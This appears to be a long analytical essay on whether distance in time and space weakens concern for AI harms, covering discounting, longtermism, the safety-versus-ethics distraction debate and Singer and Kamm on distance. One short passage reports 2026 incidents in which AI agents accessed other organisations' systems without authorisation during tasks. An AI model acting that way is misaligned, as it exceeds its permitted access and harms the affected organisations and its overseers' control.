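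Lloyd argues that time matters because people alive at different times can influence different events. Someone alive next week will be able to influence almost everything that we can influence now, while someone alive in seventy years will be able to do nothing about the seventy years in between. He thinks this shared burden creates a special obligation, much as friendship does. It is not obvious why it should, and Lloyd claims only that his argument puts the burden of proof on his critics. If he is right, distance in time weakens a duty to save. But his argument gives almost no reason to favour people who are near in space, since someone in Nairobi next week shares our future as fully as someone next door.

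Lloyd agrees with Parfit that a constant discount rate cannot apply forever, because over a long enough period it would make one life today worth more than a billion later ones. He proposes a discount that falls to some minimum above zero and stays there.

### Counting a harm for less because it may not happen

Even Parfit accepted discounting for uncertainty. If doctors will probably cure a disease within a century, a policy that might cause cases of it in 200 years is less worrying, because those cases probably won't occur. Stern's δ of 0.1% also discounts for uncertainty. He rejected pure time preference and used the figure to represent the yearly chance that humanity dies out for some unrelated reason. Over a century, it implies a nearly 10% chance that nobody will be left to benefit.

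Parfit objected to treating uncertainty as though it grew at a steady rate, because some predictions become more likely to come true the further ahead they reach. For example, very capable AI systems are at least as likely to exist within thirty years as they are to exist next year. A planner who discounted loss of control by a fixed percentage a year on grounds of uncertainty could therefore be treating its probability as falling when it is rising, and should estimate the probability itself instead.

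The right discount rate is also uncertain. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a planner unsure which of several rates to use should average the discount factors they produce. With equal odds of 1% and 3%, a harm 100 years away counts for about 21% as much as a present one, which is equivalent to a single rate of 1.6%. At 200 years, the equivalent rate falls to 1.3%. It keeps falling towards the lowest rate as the period lengthens, so uncertainty about the rate gives distant harms more weight. But Christian Gollier showed that averaging how much money would grow at each rate has the opposite result, with the equivalent rate rising towards the highest one. Greaves says that neither method is obviously inferior to the other, and traces the puzzle to both being shortcuts for a fuller calculation of expected value, which weights each outcome by its probability.

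### Longtermism and the size of the future

If later people count as much as present ones, their numbers matter a great deal. Longtermism is the view that this gives us strong reasons to act for the far future. Thornley's *Summary* of a paper by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill defines the strong version as the claim that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future.

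Greaves and MacAskill, in *The case for strong longtermism*, start from the idea that we may be living early in the history of civilisation. Lloyd gives their arithmetic. If civilisation lasts until the Earth becomes uninhabitable in about a billion years, with 10 billion people in each century, 100 quadrillion people will live in that time. A 1% chance of this means one quadrillion expected future people, or roughly 100,000 for each person alive today. The number is many times higher if people might also settle other solar systems.

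Extinction would prevent all future human lives, so even a small reduction in its probability is worth a great deal. A longtermist therefore sees the size of the future as a reason to attend to catastrophic risk, and does not count distance in time against it. This reasoning does not favour AI over asteroids or engineered diseases. Greaves and Tarsney (2023), in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, note that the standard case for longtermism rests on a small set of risks and a small set of choices.

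Critics object first to the reliance on tiny probabilities. Suppose a grant reduces the chance of extinction by one in a trillion. If extinction would prevent a quadrillion future lives, the grant saves 1,000 lives in expectation, so it ranks above a rescue that is certain to save 900 people. Philosophers call this kind of result fanaticism, and many take it as a sign that the reasoning is flawed. But ignoring small probabilities is hard to defend too. The chance of dying on any one car journey is tiny, and people still have good reason to wear a seat belt.

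Statisticians have counted car deaths, but the one-in-a-trillion figure is a guess. If the true figure is one in a hundred trillion, the grant saves ten lives and the rescue is far better. No experiment can tell us which figure is right. Published cost estimates show how much this uncertainty matters. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimate that reducing extinction risk from biotechnology costs between $0.10 and $100 for each year of life saved. Assuming 70-year lives, a $3,500 donation adds 500 future lives at the lowest cost and half a life at the highest. The same donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves about one life now. The evidence for work on AI risk is, if anything, weaker, because no AI catastrophe has occurred from which to estimate a rate.

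Others accept the figures but dispute the value placed on the 500 lives. Most of these lives belong to people who would otherwise never exist, and not everyone thinks that failing to create a person is as bad as letting one die. Lloyd grants for the sake of argument that it is, but shows that a moderate discount changes the result. If a duty to people millions of years away has less than about one five-hundredth of the strength of a duty to people now, the malaria charity is the better choice even at the most favourable price.

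People can worry about AI without being longtermists, however. A 1% chance of an event that kills everyone alive means 80 million expected deaths, not counting future people. Someone who expects such an event within ten years can take it seriously without unusual views about future generations. Longtermism probably better explains why some philosophers and donors took up the subject early, when they thought the danger was remote, than why so many people share the concern now.

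### How the subject gained a following

People worried about catastrophic risk had no victims whose stories they could tell, so they relied on books. A book can show how something that has never happened might happen, which is hard to do in a newspaper. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) made the most prominent argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) brought similar concerns to a wide readership.

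Philanthropy gave people who had read about future AI risks a way to work on them. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy published a post describing risks from advanced AI as a philanthropic opportunity. The career guide with the inconsistent definitions appeared the next year on the website of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good through their work. In 2018 Dafoe published a research agenda at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that openly stated its focus on extreme risks. By then someone persuaded by a book could find a list of open questions, advice on training, and an employer, but nobody offered data workers' advocates a comparable route.

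Online forums made it easier to join the discussion. A newcomer could post on LessWrong without a university job, a reviewer's approval or a visa to attend a conference, although the discussion was in English. Laboratories then brought the subject into the industry. OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, both presented safety as part of their purpose.

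Commercial interest probably also accounts for part of the growth in safety papers since 2023, because a method that makes a chatbot follow instructions is useful to a company whether or not it prevents a disaster. Distance in time also matters less when the people worried about a danger expect to be among its victims.

Outside this community, many people support reducing extinction risk from AI, but most of them do nothing further. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a YouGov poll from July 2023 in which 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. However, when Trippenbach and colleagues asked Americans which messages would make them act, extinction messages came last on average.

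### How the distance has shrunk

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their own agents, systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, had accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. These incidents were far smaller than the disasters people fear, and an agent can break into a system in the course of an ordinary task, without trying to escape human control. But they had dates, places and affected organisations, so journalists could report them and they could be added to databases like other harms. They also weakened Ng's comparison with Mars. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's dimensions, they moved part of loss of control towards current capabilities and greater certainty, but how extreme it could become remained as disputed as before.

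Many people also expect these harms sooner than they once did. Kestin and Soares point out that AI systems performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad more than a decade earlier than forecasters had predicted in 2021. One early success does not show that other forecasts are too late, and experts still disagree by decades about when AI will match people at most kinds of work. But discounting hardly matters to anyone who expects a catastrophe within ten years, because even at 3% a year, a harm ten years away keeps about 74% of its weight.

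Experts also disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, one of several questions on the subject asked for the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Among the 1,321 who answered it, the median was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures.

Kestin and Soares put nearly the same question to the audience of a book talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that models trained on human writing may understand human values better. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.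 Of roughly 180 people present, 89 completed matching anonymous surveys before and after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the risk | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Mean estimate of the risk | 50.5% | 56.9% |
| Agree that reducing it should be a global priority | 93% | 96% |
| Strongly agree | 73% | 85% |

The starting figures mostly reflect who attended. People who spend an evening at an event for a book with that title are not typical, and their median was ten times that of the AI researchers. Kestin and Soares also told respondents to assume that companies would develop AI largely unimpeded, while the researchers' question did not include this assumption. In 2024, the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 undergraduates whether they agreed with the global priority statement, and only about 40% did.

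The change in people's estimates is more informative than their level, but it was modest. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same estimate both times, 29 raised theirs and six lowered it. Nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered their estimates and none raised them, but these numbers are too small to show a trend.

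An hour of argument changed some newcomers' estimates without showing them any victims. But Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers, and people may feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll. The study had no comparison group that heard a talk by a sceptic, and no later survey to check whether the new estimates lasted.

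## Whether attention to one AI harm reduces attention to another

People who heard Nate Soares talk about extinction tended to leave a little more worried. Many researchers who study discrimination or labour think that worrying about a possible catastrophe takes attention away from people whom AI systems are harming now. This complaint, known as the distraction argument, became prominent in the spring of 2023.

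### The pause letter and the reply

In March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio signed it, and by early May it had more than 27,000 signatures. The signatories asked whether humanity should let machines flood its information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, or "risk loss of control of our civilization".

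The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on ever larger language models, to support the claim that AI poses profound risks. Its authors, who include Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, did not welcome the citation. They replied on 31 March, through Gebru's research institute, that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms (DAIR 2023). They listed worker exploitation and data theft, the spread of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Mitchell told Reuters that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

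The reply contains two arguments. The first is that talk of imagined "digital minds" takes up time that regulators and journalists could spend on real harms. The second is that if people come to think of a chatbot as an agent with purposes of its own, they may stop asking what its makers decided, including what they paid the people who filtered its output. "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders," the researchers wrote. If the second argument is right, talk of extinction would add to bureaucratic distance even if it took no time away from anything else.

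The charge that the letter ignored present harms was partly unfair. The letter warned about propaganda, which was already a problem. The signatories also asked for legal liability for harm caused by AI and for watermarks on synthetic media, a measure Bender, Gebru and their colleagues had proposed. But the letter does not mention discrimination or data workers.

Others soon made the quantity argument more strongly. A *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", according to *Big bang, low bar*, which replies to it. Britain's House of Lords later warned that exaggerated fears about threats to human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues. These included cyberattacks, child sexual exploitation, terrorist content and disinformation, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. That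 list leaves out the problems of people in Nairobi who label text for a living.

### The complaint in reverse

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, report a fear among people in the safety community who worry about extinction that working only on today's algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, argues that campaigns about bias have made "safety" a toxic word for the Trump administration and many in Congress, so officials who would listen to arguments about extinction never hear them. This is in tension with the post's title, and the post offers no evidence beyond the writer's impression of Washington. A reader's comment under the post also suggests that people who think racist output is the real problem with AI will look for clever ways to build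 the same systems without it. That work would draw money and talent away from alignment research and, if it succeeded, make the systems easier to sell.

Both complaints could be right about particular decisions, though they cannot both be right about every decision. Both also assume that work on one kind of harm does nothing for the other. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) dispute this in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They argue that the social and political damage done by existing systems can make other existential risks worse, so work to reduce that damage is also work on humanity's survival. They propose mechanisms but do not estimate how strong these are, and they call for further research to do so. The pause letter cites their paper in the same footnote as *Stochastic Parrots*.

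### What would have to be true

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps. Talk of extinction is supposed to have effects, such as more hype and investment in AI, that distract people from present harms. A critic can ask whether each effect occurs, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it draws anyone away from present harms. Investment did surge, for example, but the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the surge and the talk of extinction. Some companies may well prefer discussing remote dangers to discussing their own conduct, though companies have recently expressed plenty of worry about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

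The argument also depends on which resource is supposed to be scarce. If it is public concern, people might care less about biased software after hearing about the risk of extinction from AI. Journalists have limited space, funders and researchers have limited money and time, and legislators can pass only so many laws in a session. Evidence about one of these groups is of little use for judging the others, and by far the best evidence concerns the public.

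### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the public's reactions in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans. All participants came from the paid survey platform Prolific, in samples balanced for gender and ideology, and nobody could take part twice.

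Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone or politics.

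Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They came to suspect that this question mixed up two things, so in the second they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third, they asked all three questions. The table gives the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The values in the last column are corrected for the large number of hypotheses tested, and by convention a value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

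| What participants rated | Experiment and scale | Change | Corrected P |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | Third, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
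| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven rows about immediate harm show rises, though only one rise is statistically significant. If the distraction argument were true of public concern, all seven should show falls. The seventh row comes from the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That fall narrowly missed significance after correction, and it is larger than any rise on the same scale.

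The third experiment gives good reason to doubt the 0.42 fall in impact. It was larger, and each person rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. Its estimate for impact was +0.11, and the uncorrected P value of 0.45 implies a margin of error from roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall of 0.42. The second sample was half British, so a national difference could explain the discrepancy, but so could chance.

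Hoes and Gilardi also found that people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and as more within AI's capability, whatever headlines they had read. They conclude that the public is mainly concerned with immediate harms, but a person can think extinction unlikely and still worry about it more than anything else. When asked how much each outcome would matter if it happened, participants rated existential and immediate risks about the same. This is odd, since existential risks include the end of humanity and immediate ones include biased software. Perhaps people who rate one item at a time on a ten-point scale do not compare the sizes of the harms, which would fit the survey in which people valued 2,000 birds and 200,000 birds about the same.

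### What a few headlines cannot show

The experiments led some prominent people to say they had changed their minds. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for debunking claims about AI, wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument", though he had changed his view more than a year earlier. He thought the argument had failed both for the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi had studied, and for the coalitions that influence policy.

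The evidence about individuals is good but narrow. Participants read five headlines and answered questions straight afterwards. Years of coverage might have a larger effect, or people might get used to it and stop reacting. Participants were also asked directly to rate immediate harms, whereas in ordinary life distraction more likely means that the subject never comes up. Someone who would rate the trauma of content moderators as very serious in a survey may still go a year without thinking about it.

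The experiments also did not test what the reply to the pause letter said about blame. A researcher could do so by asking people who had read about rogue machines how much responsibility a company bears for what its chatbot does, and comparing their answers with a control group's. According to the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), humanlike descriptions of AI plausibly help draw attention to speculative dangers, but their causal role still needs research. The review also notes that Hoes and Gilardi leave open what happens to funding and regulation.

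No comparable study has tested the reverse complaint. The LessWrong commenter who wanted such a test pointed out that stories about bias may reduce worry about extinction even if extinction stories don't reduce worry about bias. Hoes and Gilardi showed one group only headlines about immediate harms and have made their data public, so a first test would need no new participants.

In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Emma Hoes said discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems", a more careful statement of the result than her paper's title.

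### Searches and grants after the spring of 2023

Google searches for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and organisations such as the AI Now Institute were more common after the burst of coverage of AI extinction risk in spring 2023 than in the months before it, which suggests that extinction did not crowd out these subjects. Searches for autonomous weapons fell, however. Several well-known critics of the industry, including Bender, gained Twitter followers faster than before.

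ChatGPT had made people more curious about AI in general, so a rise in searches about present harms does not by itself show whether attention to extinction reduces attention to them. A regression on search data from January 2022 onwards, controlling for general interest in AI, covered 14 topics, people and organisations connected with present harms. For ten of them, interest in extinction had no effect distinguishable from zero. It was associated with more searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased systems, and with fewer for copyright and, very slightly, for AI ethics. The largest of these effects was 0.4 standard deviations. The regression assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is unlikely, and Google searches are only a proxy for newspaper coverage. Counting articles on each harm before and after the pause letter would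 be a better test of the claim about journalists.

Funding also held up, at least at first. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000, and in August 2023 it gave the group a three-year grant of $1.33 million. Over the same period, its support for DAIR, the institute that published the reply to the pause letter, rose from about $330,000 a year to $550,000 a year. On 1 November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work centred on present harms.

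These figures rule out a sudden collapse in funding but little else. Foundations take months to approve a grant, so the August decisions may have begun before the pause letter. No one can observe what Ford would have given if nobody had been talking about extinction. The largest sums for safety also came from donors who might never have funded work on discrimination, in which case their safety grants did not reduce funding for it.

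### Where attention runs out

People can become more worried about two AI harms at once, but when the budget is fixed, spending more on one leaves less for the other. How alarm about one harm affects funding for the other depends on whether it brings in new money or only redirects existing money.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a foundation spends $100 million on AI, of which $60 million goes to present harms. Its trustees become alarmed about extinction, so they raise the total to $150 million and spend half of it on present harms. Funding for present harms falls from 60% to 50% of the total but rises from $60 million to $75 million. If the trustees had spent half on present harms without raising the total, that funding would have fallen by $10 million. A researcher who looked only at shares would record the same decline in both cases.

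Even when conference slots are limited, more papers on one AI harm need not mean fewer on another. The ethics share of conference papers held steady while safety papers multiplied, so the room for safety papers came mostly from other machine learning topics. Within ethics, fairness papers vastly outnumber papers on labour, the subject that covers data workers, and that imbalance would remain if everyone stopped writing about extinction.

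Researchers have limited time, and a doctoral student who spends five years on interpretability cannot spend them interviewing content moderators. Without that option, though, most people with her training would probably have worked in another branch of machine learning, since studying working conditions takes different skills.

Lawmaking is the form of attention closest to being in fixed supply, because a legislature has limited time and passing one bill often means dropping another. Introducing a bill takes little time by comparison. In the months after the pause letter, members of the US Congress from both parties introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy, workers' rights and election interference, so they had not forgotten present harms, though few bills of any kind become law.

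President Biden's executive order of October 2023 needed no vote in Congress and could address many AI harms at once. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests to the government, and it also dealt with discrimination, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that concern about extinction would divert lawmakers' attention, praised the order as comprehensive. Narayanan cites it as an early example of the safety and ethics coalitions benefiting from each other even though they were reluctant to work together. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, which was a loss for both coalitions.

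### Britain's institute drops bias

Britain's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, is the clearest case of a public body dropping its focus on a present harm, bias. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set it up in 2023 to examine "all the risks from social harms like bias and misinformation" up to the most extreme. McKeon (2025) reports in *Rebranded AI Security Institute to drop focus on bias and free speech* that its work covered crime and security, wider effects on society, and the possibility that AI systems would act autonomously.

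On 14 February 2025 the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its new priorities were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, disagreed. He told The Independent, in *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, that the new scope "explicitly cut out" bias and left a range of harms with no body clearly responsible for them.

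The removal of bias from the remit of the UK's AI Safety Institute does not fit the usual claim that concern about extinction distracts from present harms. Sunak's government gave the institute its broad remit in 2023, when public alarm about extinction was high. A different government dropped bias two years later, and the same announcement added fraud and child abuse, which are also present harms. Ministers chose harms that police and security services already deal with and dropped those that involve a political argument about fairness or speech. The new American administration was hostile to work on bias at the time, but the timing alone cannot show whether that influenced them.

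Ministers also said that bias was being handled elsewhere. In the UK government's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), sent to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle gave this as a reason for leaving bias out of the institute's work. In a statement to Parliament the same day, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), he cited a "fairness innovation challenge" run by his own department. Dividing the work this way is reasonable if both parts get staff and money.

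Britain's funding for AI security has certainly grown. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that the AI Security Institute had about 100 employees and £360 million of government backing by May 2026. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October the government promised it another £120 million, plus £100 million for a laboratory on biological threats. The October pledge followed months of security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so it was a response to recorded events as well as predictions. A fair test of whether attention to security reduces attention to other harms would compare these sums with what Britain spends on addressing discrimination by AI systems, year by year from 2023.

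### The American institute and the summits

The American counterpart changed in a way that neither complaint predicts. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which will receive only about $10 million this year, a small fraction of the British figure. If attention to extinction had been crowding out other concerns in Washington, the body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities should have been well funded. The LessWrong post may be right that the quarrel over bias had discredited the word "safety", but a simpler explanation is that the administration wanted fewer obstacles to American companies and regarded both kinds of concern as obstacles.

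International summits have fixed agendas, and their focus has shifted away from catastrophic risks. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with misuse, loss of control and unpredictable advances, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights, fairness and equality. The British organisers said that existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. This reasoning has some merit, because a country can regulate its own lenders, but a weapon made with AI can cross any border.

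The organisers of the February 2026 summit in New Delhi called it the AI Impact Summit and set up seven working groups. One was on safe and trusted AI, and the others covered subjects such as skills, social inclusion, science, economic development and access to computing resources. A host country can evidently change the agenda within three years if it wants to. The new agenda included the interests of poorer countries, which had been marginal at the 2023 Bletchley summit, but mostly their interest in getting the technology. None of the seven groups was devoted to the people in those countries who label data for AI.

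*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither the debate between utopia and doom nor a focus on immediate harms describes what AI may do to the Global South. Consistent with this, each side in the distraction debate tends to draw its examples from rich countries or to mention distant workers only briefly. DAIR's reply was unusual in putting exploited workers first.

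### Whether there are two sides

In the distraction argument, safety and ethics are two camps competing for the same attention. Bristow and colleagues think this division is mostly a stereotype, in which ethics researchers dismiss AI hype and safety researchers see only technical problems. Many people don't fit it. Some accept that AI may soon be very powerful but distrust the companies building it. Others, such as security professionals, open-source developers and enthusiasts for faster progress, belong to neither camp. People on both the political left and right also worry about uncontrollable AI.

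They do find real differences between safety and ethics researchers, and suggest that the root one is how likely each group thinks it is that AI will escape human control. Many safety researchers expect this to become possible if development continues, while many ethics researchers consider the chance negligible for the foreseeable future. This matters to the debate over distraction because people who put the probability near zero will regard any money spent on the problem as wasted, even if it came out of no one else's budget. The two groups also differ in values, with safety researchers leaning towards the good of the greatest number and ethics researchers towards people who are already badly off.

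The two groups agree on more than their dispute suggests. Both think companies neglect their responsibilities, blame competitive pressure, and support many of the same rules. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers and also found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. They warn that if one group handles fairness, the other handles alignment, and neither asks how the two interact, problems that involve both will be overlooked. Toxicity filters that fail speakers of African American English are one such problem.

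Bristow and colleagues concede to critics that talk of extinction has commercial value whether or not the danger is real. It makes a company's product sound powerful, attracts investors and recruits, and can steer regulators towards rules that large firms find easy to meet. Academics who speak sincerely about the danger may therefore help companies whose conduct they dislike. Some ethics researchers would cooperate more readily if safety researchers admitted this.

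They suggest, among other things, that institutions give separate teams responsibility for separate concerns, that researchers test disputed claims by experiment, and that people say publicly when they agree with the other side. Hoes and Gilardi's work is an example of the second suggestion, and Narayanan's admission comes close to the third. Britain's arrangement formally fits the first, with security in one body and bias in another, but institutions can also use a separate team to sideline a subject they don't intend to fund.

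Bristow and colleagues rely heavily on press articles, blogs and social media posts, and they withhold some references to protect individuals, so readers cannot check all of their account. They also don't demonstrate their claim that progress for one group is probably progress for the other. A wide range of opinion doesn't prevent competition for funding, since two researchers who agree on almost every law can still compete for the same $500,000 grant.

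## Whether distance changes what we owe to those harmed

Researchers may disagree about whether a wrongly arrested man in Detroit has a stronger claim on an American's help than a labeller in Nairobi does. Experiments can measure how strongly people feel obliged to help, but not how strong their obligations actually are. Philosophers have argued since the early 1970s about whether distance affects what we owe, usually using famine as the example.

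### Singer's pond

The philosopher Peter Singer wrote *Famine, Affluence and Morality* in November 1971, when about nine million refugees from East Bengal lacked food, shelter and medical care. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing "anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. A weaker version of the principle requires us to prevent only very bad things, and only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should therefore wade in, because muddy clothes matter far less than the child's life. By the same principle, people who buy clothes they don't need when they could give the money to famine relief are failing in a duty.

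The principle applies regardless of distance. Singer wrote that it makes no moral difference whether he can help a neighbour's child ten yards away or "a Bengali whose name I shall never know, ten thousand miles away". He thought this needed little defence, since anyone who accepts impartiality or equality cannot count a person for less because they are far away. He granted that people are more likely to help someone nearby, but denied that this shows they ought to help that person rather than someone farther away.

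Singer allowed that distance could matter indirectly, because a person may be better able to judge and meet a neighbour's needs. He thought that fast transport and relief workers on the spot had largely removed this advantage. So distance is irrelevant in his argument only if it affects neither a person's power to help nor her knowledge of the harm, and whether it does depends on the case. Relief agencies could spend a donation in Bengal, and the crisis was so well publicised that, as Singer observed, nobody could claim to be unaware of it. Few outsiders knew about the Kenyan labellers before January 2023, and a stranger still has no obvious way to turn £50 into therapy or higher pay for them. But a company that buys their work can change the terms of a contract by email from any distance.

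Singer also denied that a person owes less because many others could help. Suppose £5 from everyone in a similar position would be enough to feed the refugees. Each person would owe only £5 if everyone else gave that much, but Singer was fairly sure that they wouldn't. The same reasoning applies to the problem of many hands. Singer accepted that people feel less guilty about doing nothing when others do nothing too, but he thought this had no bearing on their duty.

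### Kamm's reply

Kamm thinks nearness can matter in itself. She argues from the two cases of the traveller with $500, which she calls Near Alone and Far Alone. In both, the traveller is the only person who can help, and the rescue machine is certain to work. Kamm judges that the traveller has a strong obligation to the children in the pond beside her but not to those in a distant part of the country. When she adjusted the cases so that the children's need was equally salient in both, she still thought nearness made the difference.

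Kamm looks for a reason behind the intuition, because she does not think an intuition about cases is enough. She starts from the common view that we may each give our own life and projects more weight than an impartial observer would. A person who uses this freedom, she suggests, may take on a matching duty to look after what is associated with her, such as the area around her or around her means of helping. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* points out that Kamm puts this forward only as a possibility. The suggestion would explain why someone who favours her own life should also accept some local burdens, but not why physical space should decide what counts as local, when a person may have much more to do with colleagues on another continent than with people in the next street.

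Singer wrote in *Outsiders* that, as far as he knew, nobody had disputed his claim about distance itself. But Kamm had already discussed whether distance changes our obligations in *Rescue and Harm* (1999), a response to a book by Peter Unger, who shares much of Singer's view.

In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm argues that philosophers usually consider only how far a potential helper is from the victim, when the helper's distance from the threat or from the means of stopping it can also matter. Suppose a chemical tank is leaking beside a man's house, and a river will carry the poison to a town 200 miles away. Many people would say that he has a greater responsibility to plug the leak than someone 200 miles from both the town and the tank. According to a review of her book *Intricate Ethics* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Kamm argues that anyone who denies that distance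 matters must also give up intuitions like this one.

Singer would probably accept that implication, because he doesn't treat common intuitions as evidence. The intuition may also be explained by something other than distance, since the man beside the tank can usually act sooner than anyone else and is more likely to know about the leak. If a stranger far away knew just as much and could close the valve just as quickly by remote control, it is less clear that the man beside the tank would have a greater duty. The idea that distance matters is even harder to apply to software, since the violent passages that harmed the labellers could have been stored on a server anywhere.

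Kamm's argument also assumes that people judge her two cases differently because of nearness, but Nagel and Waldmann's experiments suggest that the difference comes from how directly people learn of the suffering. *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* treats this as a problem for Singer too, because a well-known argument built on his essay uses the effect of distance to show that our moral judgments are unreliable. The finding seems much less damaging to Singer. His reason for ignoring distance is impartiality, which doesn't depend on any psychological claim, and he could say that how directly we hear of a death is as irrelevant as how far away it happens.

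### Wrongdoing and blame

Some of the intuition that distance matters may really be about blame. Hartford (2021), in *Fellow Strangers*, separates whether an act is wrong from how much blame the person deserves for it. An excuse reduces the blame without making the act less wrong. For example, cult members manipulated into poisoning their children do something terrible, but they deserve less blame than parents who do it freely.

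Hartford first considers what else distance might stand for. Social closeness does not explain the pond case, because the child is a stranger. Power to help doesn't fully explain it either, since a given sum can often do more good in a poor country than at home. She then draws on theories that tie blame to how much concern for others a person's conduct shows. A man who walks past a drowning child has to disregard suffering right in front of him. Someone who deletes an email asking for $50 to save a child in Yemen does not show the same indifference, even if deleting it is just as wrong.

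This distinction helps answer wealthy people in very unequal countries who, Hartford says, sometimes argue that ignoring the poor around them is no worse than rich foreigners ignoring the same people from abroad. One can reply that both are equally wrong, but that the people who see the poverty every day are more to blame.

It also fits what happened in Nairobi. If managers refused counselling to distressed people they saw at work, as one worker says, they showed less concern than an engineer in San Francisco who had never heard of the labellers. But ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who has chosen to stay ignorant. If a person welcomes distance because it spares him from thinking about the people affected, as one of Widder and Nafus's interviewees did, that is a sign of how little he cares about them.

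### Family, citizenship and one's own state

Most people think they owe more to some people than to others for reasons other than physical distance. *Outsiders* quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's list of those to whom we owe special kindness, which includes our parents, spouses and children, other relatives, people who have done us services, friends, neighbours, fellow countrymen and "perhaps" people of our own race. Singer argues that partiality by race once seemed as obvious to many people as partiality to relatives does now, so the strength of an intuition can't show that a special duty is justified. He proposes asking instead whether the duty can be justified impartially.

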